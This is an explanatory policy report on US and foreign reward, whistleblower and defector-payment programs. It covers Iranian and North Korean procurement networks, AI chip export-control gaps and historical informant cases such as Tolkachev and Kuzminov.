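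Laptop hosts would make good informants, because they know which companies sent the computers and often who pays them to keep the machines running. American police can also arrest them, so an offer of leniency could persuade them to inform at much lower cost than a $5 million reward.

The schemes continued through 2026. In October, The Korea Herald's *US clamps down on N. Korean IT worker schemes* (2026) reported that the Justice Department had acted against schemes that had affected more than 70 American companies. Two weeks later, the Treasury sanctioned more people for laundering the programmers' earnings. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that one of them, a Russian named Vitold Obertas, allegedly laundered at least $3.5 million in cryptocurrency from January 2025 onward. Another, Kim Ki Hyok, led a group of programmers in Russia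 and checked that they met their earnings targets. This supervision would make it dangerous for a programmer to contact Rewards for Justice, even from outside North Korea.

### Suppliers to Iran's missile and drone programs

The United States had offered a reward for information on an alleged missile supplier long before these offers. Iran Watch's *Reward for Information on Li Fangwei* (2014) reproduces an offer, made under an organized crime rewards program, of up to $5 million for information leading to the arrest or conviction of Li, a Chinese businessman also known as Karl Lee. The United States accused him of being a principal supplier to Iran's ballistic missile program and of using a large network of front companies to move millions of dollars through American banks.

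Earlier pressure had not stopped Li. According to The Daily Beast's *Tehran’s Chinese Missile Man*, American officials first urged China to act against him in about 2006, and New York authorities indicted him on 119 counts in 2009. The later federal indictment alleged that he and his associates were still doing business in New York City in 2011.

When the US government announced the reward in April 2014, it also sanctioned eight trading firms that Li allegedly ran and seized close to $7 million, as TIME's *Wanted* reported. The reward did not lead to that seizure, because the two were announced together. The United States has not arrested Li in the twelve years since. An informant who gave his exact address in China would have earned nothing unless the Chinese police were willing to arrest him or he traveled to a country that was.

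Li's network seems to have survived at least in part. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) examined a US criminal case against Li's associate Qiao and a company called Sinotech Dalian, which the Treasury had sanctioned in 2014 and identified as part of the network.

Rewards for Justice now uses larger rewards to target Iran's suppliers and does not require an arrest. In March 2025 it offered up to $15 million for information on Liu Baoxia and three other Chinese nationals. The State Department accuses them of using front companies since 2007 to buy American electronics for Shiraz Electronics Industries and other firms that supply Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Iran International's *US offers $15M for info on Chinese tech suppliers to Iran* reports that the parts could be used in drones and ballistic missiles and that the Justice Department charged the four in January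 2024.

A tip qualifies for this reward if it leads to the disruption of the Revolutionary Guards' financial mechanisms. Someone in Hong Kong who knew which bank account Liu's customers paid into could therefore earn a reward even if Liu never left China. Financial disruption is a more realistic goal than arresting her, but success is harder to recognize. If a bank closes one account and the network opens another under a new company name, the government could reasonably count that as disruption even though shipments of parts continue.

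A week before the offer on Liu, the program offered up to $15 million for information on the finances of a drone-production arm of the Revolutionary Guards. This may well be Kimia Part Sivan, the drone maker in the July 2026 offer, because Washington calls that company the drone production arm of the Guards' Quds Force, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. If so, the company was still important enough to justify another $15 million offer sixteen months later.

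The program expanded its offers on Iran several times in 2026. The National reported on 23 July that the program had added two employees to its offer on the company aiding Iran's missile program. In late September, the State Department offered up to $15 million for information on financial networks linked to senior officials in the Guards' air force, according to Sky News Arabia's *15 مليون دولار مكافأة.. واشنطن تبحث عن ممولي الحرس الثوري*. The $20 million offer on Iran's nuclear program followed in November, and no payment under it was publicly known by early December.

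None of these offers on Iran has a publicly acknowledged result either. In July 2026, American officials sanctioned a network that allegedly used aviation and logistics companies in Iran, Italy and Russia to obtain arms and drone components, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US sanctions IRGC weapons network, Iran escalates attacks in Strait of Hormuz*. A confidential tip may have exposed that network, but the offers had not deterred Iran's suppliers as a group.

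### The offer to a tanker captain

In 2019 the United States offered money directly to someone who controlled the Adrian Darya 1, an Iranian tanker carrying 2.1 million barrels of crude oil. Gibraltar had detained the ship for several weeks on suspicion of taking the oil to Syria. It released the ship in August after Iran gave assurances about its destination, but American officials still wanted to seize it.

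On 26 August Brian Hook, who led the State Department's Iran Action Group, emailed the captain, Akhilesh Kumar, with "good news". Radio Farda's *US Offered Millions In Cash To Captain Of Iranian Tanker* (2019) reports that Hook personally offered him several million dollars to take the ship somewhere the United States could seize it. The State Department confirmed the offer after the Financial Times revealed it, according to BBC's *Iran tanker*.

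Kumar ignored the first email. The Week reports that Hook wrote again two days later, promising him "any life you wish" if he took the money and warning that life would otherwise be "much harder for you". USIP's *U.S. Sanctions Iranian Tanker* reports that on 30 August the Treasury sanctioned the ship and Kumar, whom it accused of supporting a terrorist organization. Mohammad Javad Zarif, then Iran's foreign minister, called the emails "outright blackmail".

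Rewards for Justice pays for information, and a person who sees its advertisement can safely ignore it. Hook privately offered Kumar money to hand over a ship, and the government punished Kumar within days when he did not. Kumar also had little chance of remaining anonymous, because his employer would have known who was responsible as soon as the tanker changed course.

Hook told the Financial Times that he had contacted about a dozen captains in this way. No captain is publicly known to have accepted. A surrendered oil tanker would be hard to hide, so these approaches probably failed.

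## Whistleblower awards for sanctions and export-control violations

The Secretary of State decides how much Rewards for Justice pays, but a whistleblower award is usually a share of the money the government collects from a lawbreaker because of a tip. Most of the American programs discussed here set that share between 10 and 30 percent, so an informant can estimate the award from the likely penalty.

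A whistleblower's share of a penalty can be very large. In May 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American securities law, awarded nearly $279 million to one person, roughly what Rewards for Justice says it has paid in total. The money comes from lawbreakers, so a large award costs taxpayers little. But the government pays only after it has collected a penalty, which can take years, and it pays nothing for a tip about conduct it can't penalize.

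### The Treasury's program for sanctions tips

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that works against money laundering, runs the main American award program for sanctions tips. Its legal basis is the U.S. Code's *Whistleblower incentives and protections*, which Congress put into its current form through changes in January 2021 and December 2022. The first change offered up to 30 percent of penalties for tips about breaches of anti-money-laundering rules, but it set no minimum and required Congress to appropriate the money before FinCEN could pay anyone. The second guaranteed successful informants at least 10 percent, created a fund to pay them, and extended the program to sanctions laws, most importantly the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most American sanctions.

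FinCEN's proposed rule, *Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2026), explains how the program would work. An informant submits a form online, anonymously if she prefers. The Treasury or the Justice Department must then win or settle a case with penalties of more than $1 million. FinCEN may add up smaller penalties from closely related cases, so three of $500,000 each would be enough. It then posts a notice of the case on a Treasury website, and the informant has 90 days to apply for her award. Nobody has to tell her about the notice, so she might have to keep checking the website for years.

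FinCEN would presume that an informant should receive the full 30 percent of the money collected if that share is $15 million or less. The SEC makes a similar presumption only up to $5 million. An informant can ask a federal appeals court to review a refusal to grant an award, but not the size of an award. Rewards for Justice allows neither kind of appeal.

FinCEN must protect an informant's identity from the time she sends the tip, but a defendant may have a right to learn who she is, and FinCEN may give her name to foreign police if it considers this necessary to enforce the law. An informant who wants to apply for the award anonymously needs a lawyer, and FinCEN can demand her name before paying. The State Department's statutory power to protect an informant's identity, by contrast, is tied to payment.

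Foreigners are eligible for awards, and so are people who took part in the wrongdoing, unless a court has convicted them of a related crime. A bookkeeper who helped disguise payments for a procurement network could therefore claim an award, but he could still be prosecuted. Company directors and compliance staff would generally have to wait 120 days before reporting what they learned, to give their employer time to act. This delay makes sense for a bank, but a front company could use it to empty its accounts.

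### Why tips about Iran and North Korea may earn less

FinCEN would not count a violator's forfeited property, frozen assets or money that goes to the United States Victims of State Sponsored Terrorism Fund. By law, that fund receives all criminal fines and 75 percent of civil penalties from sanctions cases that involve business with a country the United States lists as a state sponsor of terrorism, such as Iran or North Korea.

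Suppose a bank pays a $40 million civil penalty for handling an Iranian missile supplier's payments. The victims' fund receives $30 million, and the informant's award is calculated from the remaining $10 million. She could expect $3 million, instead of the $12 million she could expect if the award were based on the full penalty. If the $40 million were a criminal fine, she would get nothing.

The victims have a strong claim to this money, but the result is awkward for a program meant to help stop the financing of weapons proliferation. FinCEN nevertheless issued a bulletin on 10 September 2026 asking for tips on violations tied to Iranian proxies and their helpers, with possible awards, according to the news site Newsroom America. In November FinCEN identified about $14.7 billion in potentially Iran-linked financial activity between January 2025 and August 2026.

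Penalties go into the award fund until it holds $300 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Whistleblower Incentives and Protections*. If the fund runs short, successful informants have to wait for payment. A single 30 percent award on a $1 billion penalty would use up all $300 million.

There is almost no evidence yet on how well the program works. Covington's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Implement Its Whistleblower Program* (2026), a law firm's summary from April, notes that FinCEN had accepted tips since May 2021 but had announced no awards. The bureau did not open a dedicated website for tips until February 2026, according to McGuireWoods' *300 Million Reasons to Talk* (2026). Public comment on the proposed rule closed on 1 June, and as of early December FinCEN appears to have neither issued a final rule nor announced a first award. Anyone who has already applied for an award would have to apply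 again once the rule is final.

FinCEN received an average of 87 original tips a year from 2021 to 2024. It expects that number to at least double once the rule takes effect. This is plausible because, until now, FinCEN has asked people to take a risk for an award it had no settled procedure for paying.

### The Justice Department and SEC programs

The Justice Department's corporate whistleblower pilot began in August 2024 and expanded to cover corporate sanctions offenses in May 2025. A whistleblower can receive up to 30 percent of the first $100 million in forfeited proceeds and up to 5 percent of the next $400 million, for a maximum award of $50 million. There is no guaranteed minimum.

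The pilot counts forfeitures but not fines toward an award, while FinCEN would do the reverse. If a company pays $40 million in a sanctions case, the informant's award from either program could depend on whether the settlement classifies the money as a forfeiture or a fine. Prosecutors and defense lawyers negotiate the classification, and the informant has no say in it.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Its program covers securities law, so it would apply to diverted goods only indirectly, for instance if a company listed in New York hid illegal sales from its shareholders. The *Issue Brief* from IAPS, an AI policy think tank, credits the program with helping to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over the past decade. That is good evidence that awards work against companies with a lot to lose in the United States,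 but weaker evidence that they would work in sanctions cases, where the violator may be a two-person trading firm in Hong Kong that can close quickly.

### Foreign officials and foreign secrecy laws

The programs differ most in how they treat foreign officials. SEC rules exclude anyone who acquired the information while working for a foreign government or one of its agencies or "instrumentalities". In bribery cases, American courts have counted some state-owned companies as instrumentalities, so an engineer at a state-owned chipmaker might be ineligible too.

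FinCEN's proposed rule would exclude from awards foreign officials and government contractors who were acting in the normal course of their duties, though the statute doesn't require this. FinCEN says that paying officials could create a perception that the United States is "interfering with foreign sovereignty" and could make other governments less willing to cooperate under existing treaties.

Rewards for Justice could pay a customs officer who sent in her ministry's hidden shipping records from home. FinCEN probably could not, because she learned of the records while doing her job, and its rule seems to exclude her for that even if she reported them off duty. The SEC would exclude her even if she had learned of them off duty.

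The Treasury's concern about sovereignty is hard to reconcile with the State Department's $20 million offer for information on Iran's nuclear program, which plainly invites Iranian state employees to inform on their government. One explanation is that FinCEN needs help from foreign police and bank regulators in ordinary cases, while the United States gets little cooperation from Iran that such an offer could put at risk.

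FinCEN's rule is much less protective of foreign secrecy laws. It would bar an award if an American court found that the informant had committed an American crime to get the information, but not if she had broken another country's secrecy law. A bank clerk who reported an ordinary sanctions violation by a private company could therefore be a lawful whistleblower under American law and still be considered a spy in her own country.

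### The gap in export controls

None of these programs is designed for reporting the smuggling of advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces American limits on chip exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. For most of the preceding two decades, IEEPA had provided the legal authority for the export rules. Because Congress gave the rules their own statute in 2018, they were not covered when it added IEEPA to FinCEN's program in 2022.

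Smuggling chips to Iran would usually violate sanctions as well as export controls, so a tip about it could fall under FinCEN's program. Smuggling them to China often would not violate sanctions, because the United States has no general embargo on China. FinCEN can count a BIS penalty only as a "related action", which requires the same tip to have also led to a successful Treasury or Justice Department case under a law the program covers.

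BIS especially needs insiders because its cases often depend on what a company knew. Lawfare explains that exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations, and that BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence of "knowledge". In Lawfare's example, the research firm TechInsights found that a chip sold by Huawei, the Chinese technology company, appeared to come from a factory of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which then reported the matter to American authorities. By then, millions of chips had already gone to China. Although examining a chip can show who made it, investigators usually need emails or a witness to show that a manager ignored a suspicious order.

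The proposed U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would create an award program at BIS. Its findings emphasize AI chips, but awards would be available for any violation of the 2018 act. The main terms of the Senate version are:

- The Secretary of Commerce may pay 10 to 30 percent of the fine collected, with no minimum fine. A smuggler's $300,000 fine could therefore earn an informant $30,000 to $90,000.
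- BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, to open an investigation. It would have to update the informant at least every 90 days.
- Informants could report anonymously, but might have to identify themselves to collect, and would have to submit their information under penalty of perjury.
- Foreigners would be eligible unless they were on one of three American sanctions or export blacklists.
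- Fines from successful tips would go into a fund that pays the awards and the cost of reviewing reports.

Because the bill says the Secretary "may" pay awards, the Secretary could refuse to pay someone whose tip led to a large fine, and the bill sets out no appeal. The drafting is also flawed, because the bill would establish a program to reward tips that lead to fines or forfeitures, but its award formula covers only fines. An informant whose tip let agents seize a warehouse of smuggled chips would get no award if there was no fine.

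The bill does not exclude foreign officials, so the customs officer could claim an award, and perhaps even a colleague whose ministry had told him to share the records could. This may be an oversight, since the Senate did exclude federal employees acting within the scope of their duties. It may also reflect how supporters see the problem. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, called AI "the defining technology of the new Cold War" in an announcement from Rep. Kean's office.

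An employee who suffered retaliation could sue in an American court for reinstatement and double back pay. This remedy may not be available to someone working abroad for a foreign distributor. In *Liu v. Siemens* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the SEC program's protection against retaliation did not cover a Taiwanese man who worked for Siemens in China. The new bill makes foreigners eligible to be whistleblowers but doesn't clearly extend the protection to workplaces overseas.

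The Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2026, unanimously, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). A companion bill has been before the House since November 2025, according to The Lobby News' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, but the House appears not to have held a vote by early December 2026. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

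Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported on 3 December that the scandal surrounding Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could lead to new limits on chip sales. Congress was considering three chip-security bills for the annual defense authorization act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips, possibly through signals from the chips themselves. Tracking would make some tips unnecessary, but a signal showing that a chip is in the wrong city would not reveal who arranged the shipment, and BIS would still need evidence of that to penalize anyone.

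### One diversion and five possible awards

Suppose an employee in a Southeast Asian distributor's shipping office notices that servers containing restricted AI chips are leaving for China. The invoices name a local data center, but he has delivery notes with an address in Shenzhen and messages in which his manager tells the staff to change the labels. He sends everything to BIS, and the company agrees to pay a $40 million penalty.

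The award is the chosen percentage multiplied by the money collected:

| What happens | Money that counts | Possible award |
|---|---|---|
| The chips bill is law and BIS collects the full penalty | $40 million | $4 million to $12 million |
| The bill is law, but the company collapses after paying $15 million | $15 million | $1.5 million to $4.5 million |
| The bill is not law and only BIS acts | None | Nothing |
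| The bill is not law, but the Treasury also collects $2 million because of the same tip | $42 million | $4.2 million to $12.6 million |
| The violator is a foreign ministry that pays nothing | None | Nothing |

The Treasury's $2 million penalty matters so much because it brings the BIS penalty into FinCEN's program as a related action. The Treasury might impose such a penalty if the distributor had also sold servers to a sanctioned company. FinCEN's proposed presumption would then favor an award of the full $12.6 million. An informant's lawyer would therefore have good reason to look for a sanctions violation, however small, in any export-control case.

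Now suppose the distributor did nothing wrong. A foreign ministry bought the servers for a research office in the distributor's country, promised to keep them there, then secretly shipped them home. The employee learns of this from a driver and reports it with equally good evidence.

BIS could blacklist the ministry, which would make its next purchase harder. But BIS could not realistically collect $40 million, because the ministry would ignore a fine and foreign governments' property in the United States has broad legal protection from seizure. If BIS collected nothing, a 30 percent award would be zero, however valuable the Secretary of Commerce considered the tip. FinCEN and the Justice Department would have no money to share either.

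The award depends on who broke the law, not on who ended up with the chips. If the distributor had knowingly helped the ministry, the employee could still receive a share of the distributor's penalty. But the tip about the ministry acting alone might well be more valuable to the United States, because it could reveal an undeclared government computing project. Rewards for Justice can pay without a penalty, but no ground in its statute clearly covers AI chips. An intelligence service is therefore the most likely to pay the employee.

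## Payments and protection for defectors and agents from weapons programs

Intelligence services rarely publish what they pay. But a CIA history, a Swiss criminal trial and a series of leaks have provided figures for payments to several people who worked in weapons programs or supplied them. South Korea and Ukraine also publish prices for what defectors bring with them.

### The insider's choice

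The engineer who knows about the hidden rocket plant has reason to inform a rival state if

*pV + S + C > qL*

On the left, *p* is the chance that the rival pays her, *V* is what the money would be worth to her, *S* is the value of safety abroad, and *C* is the value of acting on her convictions. On the right, *q* is the chance that her own government finds out, and *L* is what she and her family would then lose. Comparing the two sides requires a single unit, which means putting a dollar figure on a prison sentence. She might reasonably find that absurd, but the comparison still helps show which changes to an offer would matter.

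These numbers are invented. She expects $2 million if the rival pays but sees only a 5 percent chance of that, so the offer is worth $100,000 to her. She values the slim hope of relocation at $150,000 and acting on her belief that her government should honor the missile agreement at $100,000, which brings the left side to $350,000. She sees a 10 percent chance that her government will catch her, and would give up $5 million to avoid the consequences. Her expected loss of $500,000 is greater than the $350,000 she expects to gain, so she keeps quiet.

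| What changes | Expected gain | Expected loss | Does she inform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $350,000 | $500,000 | No |
| The reward doubles to $4 million | $450,000 | $500,000 | No |
| She thinks payment is 15 percent likely | $550,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
| The chance of detection falls to 5 percent | $350,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
| Her family is already abroad, so the loss falls to $3 million | $350,000 | $300,000 | Yes |

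With these numbers, the rival would have to offer more than $5 million to change her mind with money alone. It would do better to convince her that it really pays, which is hard for a program that keeps its payments secret.

The terms also affect one another. Spending a large payment makes an informant more likely to be detected, and relocation is worth much less to her if her children stay behind. The inequality assumes that she can keep quiet and be left alone, which is not true of every informant.

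### Adolf Tolkachev

Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow radar institute, spied for the CIA from 1978 to 1985. He approached Americans seven times over fourteen months before the agency called him. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003), a history based on CIA files, reports that headquarters feared he was a "dangle", a false volunteer controlled by the KGB, the Soviet security service. In his last note, Tolkachev gave his name and address and wrote that he would give up if nobody answered.

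He needed a safe way to get in touch and a way to prove he was genuine, not an advertisement to persuade him. A modern program that accepts messages through Tor makes contact much easier, but its staff still have to work out whom to believe.

Tolkachev earned about 350 rubles a month. In December 1979 the CIA gave him more than 100,000 rubles, or roughly 24 years' pay. By May 1980 it had agreed to pay him $200,000 for his work in 1979, equal to the American president's salary at the time, and more for each later year. The CIA kept most of this money in an account that earned 8.75 percent interest, until he could escape to the United States. The balance had passed $1 million by the end of 1983.

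He bargained hard over these sums. He asked for a figure with "six zeroes", and later persuaded the agency to convert his interest at the black-market exchange rate, which gave him over four times as many rubles. But he told his CIA contact that he didn't really need the money and wanted it as proof that the agency valued his work. He said he was hostile to the Soviet state partly because it had executed his wife's mother in 1938 and sent her father to a labor camp.

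Royden largely accepts this explanation, but notes that Tolkachev bought a car and a country house, presumably with CIA money. Conviction seems to explain why he volunteered, since he kept trying for over a year before anyone offered him anything. The money may have helped convince him that the risk was still worth taking.

In 1979 American military analysts thought that his information had already saved up to five years of research and development. The CIA could have afforded to pay him more, but he couldn't safely spend the money. The agency searched antique shops in seven cities for old Russian gold jewelry that he could pass off as an inheritance from his mother. When a security investigation at his institute frightened him in April 1983, he took his spy equipment and the CIA's money to his country house and burned what he could.

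It is unclear how much cash Tolkachev had when the KGB caught him. In a Politburo transcript published by the National Security Archive (2016), the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, put it at two million rubles. Royden mentions only about 200,000 rubles in payments after the fire. He may have omitted some payments, Tolkachev may have kept some of the earlier money, or Gorbachev may have had the wrong figure. The transcript undercuts a former CIA historian's theory that the whole operation was a KGB hoax.

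Safety abroad mattered very little to Tolkachev because his family did not want to leave. The CIA had considered smuggling him, his wife and their son into Finland in a hidden compartment of a vehicle, but his wife had said she would be too homesick, and his son wanted to stay near his friends. By his own account, Tolkachev had told neither of them about his spying. He refused an escape plan in 1983 and again in 1984.

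Tolkachev was careful to avoid detection, but CIA staff could still expose him. In April 1983 the agency dismissed Edward Lee Howard, whom it had been preparing to work with Tolkachev in Moscow. Howard almost certainly betrayed him to the KGB, and another CIA officer, Aldrich Ames, separately gave the Soviets Tolkachev's name in 1985. The Soviet Union executed Tolkachev in September 1986.

Royden found no sign that the authorities had imprisoned Tolkachev's wife or son. But David Hoffman's 2015 book on the case, *The Billion Dollar Spy*, reports that his wife went to prison.

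### The Tinner family

Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, and his sons Urs and Marco made equipment for Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani nuclear scientist whose smuggling network supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea. They also helped the CIA break up that network. Albright and Rietz attended the family's trial in 2012 and describe it in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*. The Tinners had signed a $1 million contract with a CIA front company in June 2003. Friedrich testified that they also received a daily rate, fees, and payments for goods they had made for Khan's network but could no longer sell to it.

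The total the CIA paid is in dispute. The New York Times, as summarized by Dawn, cited unnamed officials who said the CIA had paid $10 million over four years, some of it in a suitcase. The Swiss judges had evidence of 25.6 million francs in income, of which 22.5 million came from Khan's deputy, B.S.A. Tahir, leaving only 3.1 million from the CIA and any other customers. The judges' figure could easily be too low, because the court lacked most of the family's accounts and cash handed over in a suitcase leaves no bank record.

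Even if the CIA paid the Tinners $10 million, Khan's network had probably paid them more, but by 2003 the family was having trouble getting money from Tahir. The judges concluded that the Tinners had cooperated mainly because they needed money and feared the consequences of refusing. Their choice therefore differed from the engineer's, because if they had turned the CIA down, they would have lost a customer and might still have gone to prison.

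Swiss law prohibits working for a foreign intelligence service, but in 2007 the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, canceled an investigation into the Tinners' work for the CIA, according to the Arms Control Association. The council also secretly ordered the destruction of most of the evidence in the separate smuggling case, about 900,000 files. Crail reports in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* that the files included a design for an advanced nuclear weapon.

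The government said it destroyed the evidence to keep such designs from spreading, which was a real danger. But the United States had also been pressing the government to treat the family leniently, and a trial would have exposed CIA operations on Swiss soil. *Wilderness of mirrors* (Barker, 2009) describes a later parliamentary report that accused the cabinet of destroying the evidence illegally.

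Prosecutors rebuilt the case from copies that the government had missed. In 2012 all three Tinners admitted helping Libya's nuclear weapons program. Urs received a sentence of about four years and Marco about two and a half, and both had already spent that long in custody. Friedrich received two years of probation.

The CIA's backing may have made things worse for the sons. Swiss courts refused to release them before trial because they might flee, possibly with the agency's help. The judges then gave the family little credit for informing, partly because the Tinners would not describe what they had done and partly because the work broke Swiss law. Albright and Rietz argue that the United States should have told the family to cooperate with Swiss prosecutors from the start and ask for lighter sentences.

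### Shahram Amiri

Shahram Amiri worked at an Iranian university linked to the defense ministry. He disappeared during a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia in June 2009, reappeared in the United States, and flew home in July 2010. American officials said he had defected and then changed his mind. Amiri said American agents had kidnapped and tortured him, and WBUR (2010) reported his claim that the CIA had offered him $50 million to stay.

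American officials said that the CIA had paid Iranian nuclear scientist Shahram Amiri over $5 million, according to Federal News Network's *U.S. paid Iranian nuclear scientist $5 million for aid to CIA* (2010), which summarizes a Washington Post report. Asharq Al-Awsat's *CIA paid Iranian scientist $5 million* adds that the money came from a secret program to attract people with information on Iran's nuclear work. Amiri denied receiving it. But an Iranian intelligence source told a newspaper that Iran had instructed him to accept the offer, according to HaghighatNejad's *The Saga of Shahram Amiri* (2016).

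Accounts of what the CIA got for its money also conflict. Some American officials told reporters that he had been a source inside Iran for years and had provided significant original information. A former CIA official said that he knew almost nothing beyond gossip from other scientists. Officials who had approved a $5 million payment had an obvious reason to call it a success, as Iran did to play down his importance.

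He had left his wife and young son in Iran. American officials thought he went back because he feared what the Iranian government might do to them. His mother later said that Iranian officials had ordered the family to stand outside the Saudi embassy every day and shout that the Saudis had abducted him.

Financial sanctions kept one Iranian nuclear scientist from taking his payment home, according to an American official in HeraldNet's *Abductee or defector, nuclear scientist back in Iran*. Iran welcomed him as a hero, then detained him and, in August 2016, executed him. Fortune's *Iran Executes Nuclear Scientist for Spying for U.S* (2016) reports that a court had convicted him of spying for Washington.

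If the American account is right, the CIA paid Amiri as promised, but the money did him no good. He could use it only in the United States, where he couldn't protect his family. Getting his wife and son out first would have been difficult and might have exposed him, but it would probably have done more to keep him in the United States than another $5 million.

### Published prices in South Korea and Ukraine

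South Korea pays North Korean defectors for what they bring with them, at rates set by decree. In March 2017 its unification ministry proposed raising the maximum reward for intelligence fourfold, to 1 billion won (about $860,000), which DW reports was the first adjustment in 20 years. The new rates probably took effect that May, when the government amended the decree, and it does not appear to have raised them since.

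In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine offered money to Russian servicemen who handed over their equipment, including $500,000 for a combat helicopter. The offer followed a precedent from the Korean War, when the United States offered cash for Soviet-built jets in Operation Moolah.

| What the defector brings | South Korea's maximum since 2017 | Ukraine's price since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
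| Intelligence | 1 billion won (about $860,000) | None published |
| Combat aircraft | 1 billion won (about $860,000) | $1 million |
| Tank | 300 million won (about $260,000) | $100,000 |

A set price for equipment removes much of the doubt about payment, because a pilot who lands a fighter at the right airfield has obviously delivered it. An engineer who reports a hidden plant has to wait while analysts decide what her information is worth. A fixed price for information would also tempt people to invent some. South Korea offers up to 1 billion won for intelligence, so its officials still judge the value. Hwang Jang-yop, a senior North Korean ideologist who defected in 1997, reportedly received 250 million won, the maximum at the time.

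These rewards are far larger than what ordinary defectors receive. The basic settlement payment was due to rise to $11,270 in 2025, according to *Settlement funding for N. Korean defectors to rise to $11,270 in 2025* (The Korea Times, 2024). A South Korean official said the 2017 increase was made because many North Koreans hesitate to defect for fear that they won't be able to make a living. Smugglers also charge large fees (NPR, 2017). South Korea pays the reward after arrival, so a poor defector needs savings, relatives abroad or a smuggler who will wait for payment.

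The increase had no visible effect on the number of defectors. The Ministry of Unification's *Settlement Support for North Korean Defectors* lists 1,418 arrivals in 2016, 1,127 in 2017 and 1,137 in 2018. The number fell to 229 in 2020, when North Korea sealed its border during the pandemic, and was 223 in 2025. Only 25 of the 2025 arrivals were men, who are probably more likely than women to have served in a missile unit or worked in a weapons plant. These totals cannot rule out an effect on weapons insiders, because two or three more engineers a year would be valuable but too few to notice in them. But no plausible reward would increase arrivals as much as an easier border crossing would.

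### Maksim Kuzminov

Maksim Kuzminov, a Russian helicopter pilot, took up Ukraine's offer and flew a Mi-8 carrying aircraft parts into Ukraine in August 2023. He had arranged the flight with Ukrainian military intelligence, which first helped his family leave Russia. The two other crew members did not know about the plan, and both died. Ukraine said it would pay him the equivalent of $500,000, and he publicly urged other Russians to follow him.

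His arrangements avoided most of the problems Tolkachev and Amiri had faced. He knew how much he would be paid, he could prove he had delivered, and Russia could not punish the relatives who had left. He also said he opposed the war, so he had a motive besides money.

But Ukraine had made him famous to attract other pilots, and masked men on Russian state television threatened to kill him. He moved to Spain under a new name instead of staying in Ukraine, where he would have had closer protection. In February 2024 gunmen shot him dead in a garage in Villajoyosa. Ukrainian officials said he had invited a former girlfriend to visit, which may have revealed where he was. The head of Russia's foreign intelligence service called him a "moral corpse". Russia has not admitted responsibility, and nobody is publicly known to have been convicted.

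The engineer's calculation counts detection as a single risk, but a defector whose name is public may be in danger for life. Ukraine's publicity campaign increased that danger for the pilot who defected. The campaign might have encouraged other pilots to follow him, but his murder gave them a good reason not to.

Private offers may have exceeded the published prices. In November 2025 Russia's security service, the FSB, said that Ukrainian and British intelligence had offered pilots $3 million to steal a MiG-31 fighter armed with a hypersonic missile. The FSB had reasons to exaggerate, but the figure is plausible because such a missile would be worth far more to Western analysts than an ordinary jet.

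### Money against motive and family

These cases are a biased sample because they became public when somebody was arrested, tried or killed, or returned home. An agent who spied for years and then retired quietly would leave no such record. The cases show how the arrangements can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents get caught.

Money seems to have mattered most to the Tinners, who were businessmen in a neutral country and risked prison but not execution. A large cash reward is probably best suited to people like them, such as the brokers and bookkeepers who handle payments for procurement networks. Someone inside a closed state can rarely spend the money there, and may care more about whether the payer can get their family out of the country.

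The size of a reward still matters. Defectors need money to live on, and a very low offer suggests that the payer doesn't take the risk seriously. Tolkachev complained after the CIA had paid him only a few thousand rubles, and was satisfied once it paid him properly. Once the pay is adequate, though, increasing it can make an agent less safe.

### Permission to settle in the United States

American law offers several routes for informants who need to move. The S-6 visa, which Congress created in 1994, fits Rewards for Justice most closely. It covers up to 50 informants a year who have reliable information about a terrorist organization or operation, are in danger because of it, and are eligible for a reward under the program's statute. Their spouses, children and parents may come too.

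The visa lasts at most three years. To stay permanently, the informant must have received a reward, and the information must have substantially helped to prevent an act of terrorism against Americans or to investigate or prosecute someone for one. The Secretary of State's decision on payment, which cannot be reviewed, can therefore also determine whether a family may remain in the country.

The S-6 visa would suit an accountant for a designated terrorist organization such as the Revolutionary Guards, but it might not suit a rocket engineer whose plant belonged to a defense ministry without that designation.

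The CIA has a broader power under the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949. If its director, the Attorney General and the head of immigration agree that admitting someone would serve national security or the intelligence mission, that person and their immediate family can settle permanently even if immigration law would otherwise exclude them. Congress capped this at 100 people a year, including relatives. If every informant brought a spouse and two children, 25 informants could settle each year, including those with no connection to weapons programs.

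Even this route doesn't guarantee continued support. A couple who said they had spied for the CIA in the former Eastern bloc sued the agency for cutting off a stipend it had allegedly promised them for life. In *Tenet v. Doe* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that courts could not hear the case because it depended on a secret espionage agreement. Recruited agents, like people who answer public reward offers, therefore have to trust the payer to keep its promises.

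The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 made up to 750 visas available, not counting spouses and children, to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other high-technology fields. It also waived the usual requirement of a job offer. Congress wanted to keep unemployed weapons scientists from selling their skills to countries such as Iran. The program lapsed in 1996. Congress revived it in 2002 with a limit of 950 visas, and it expired again in 2006.

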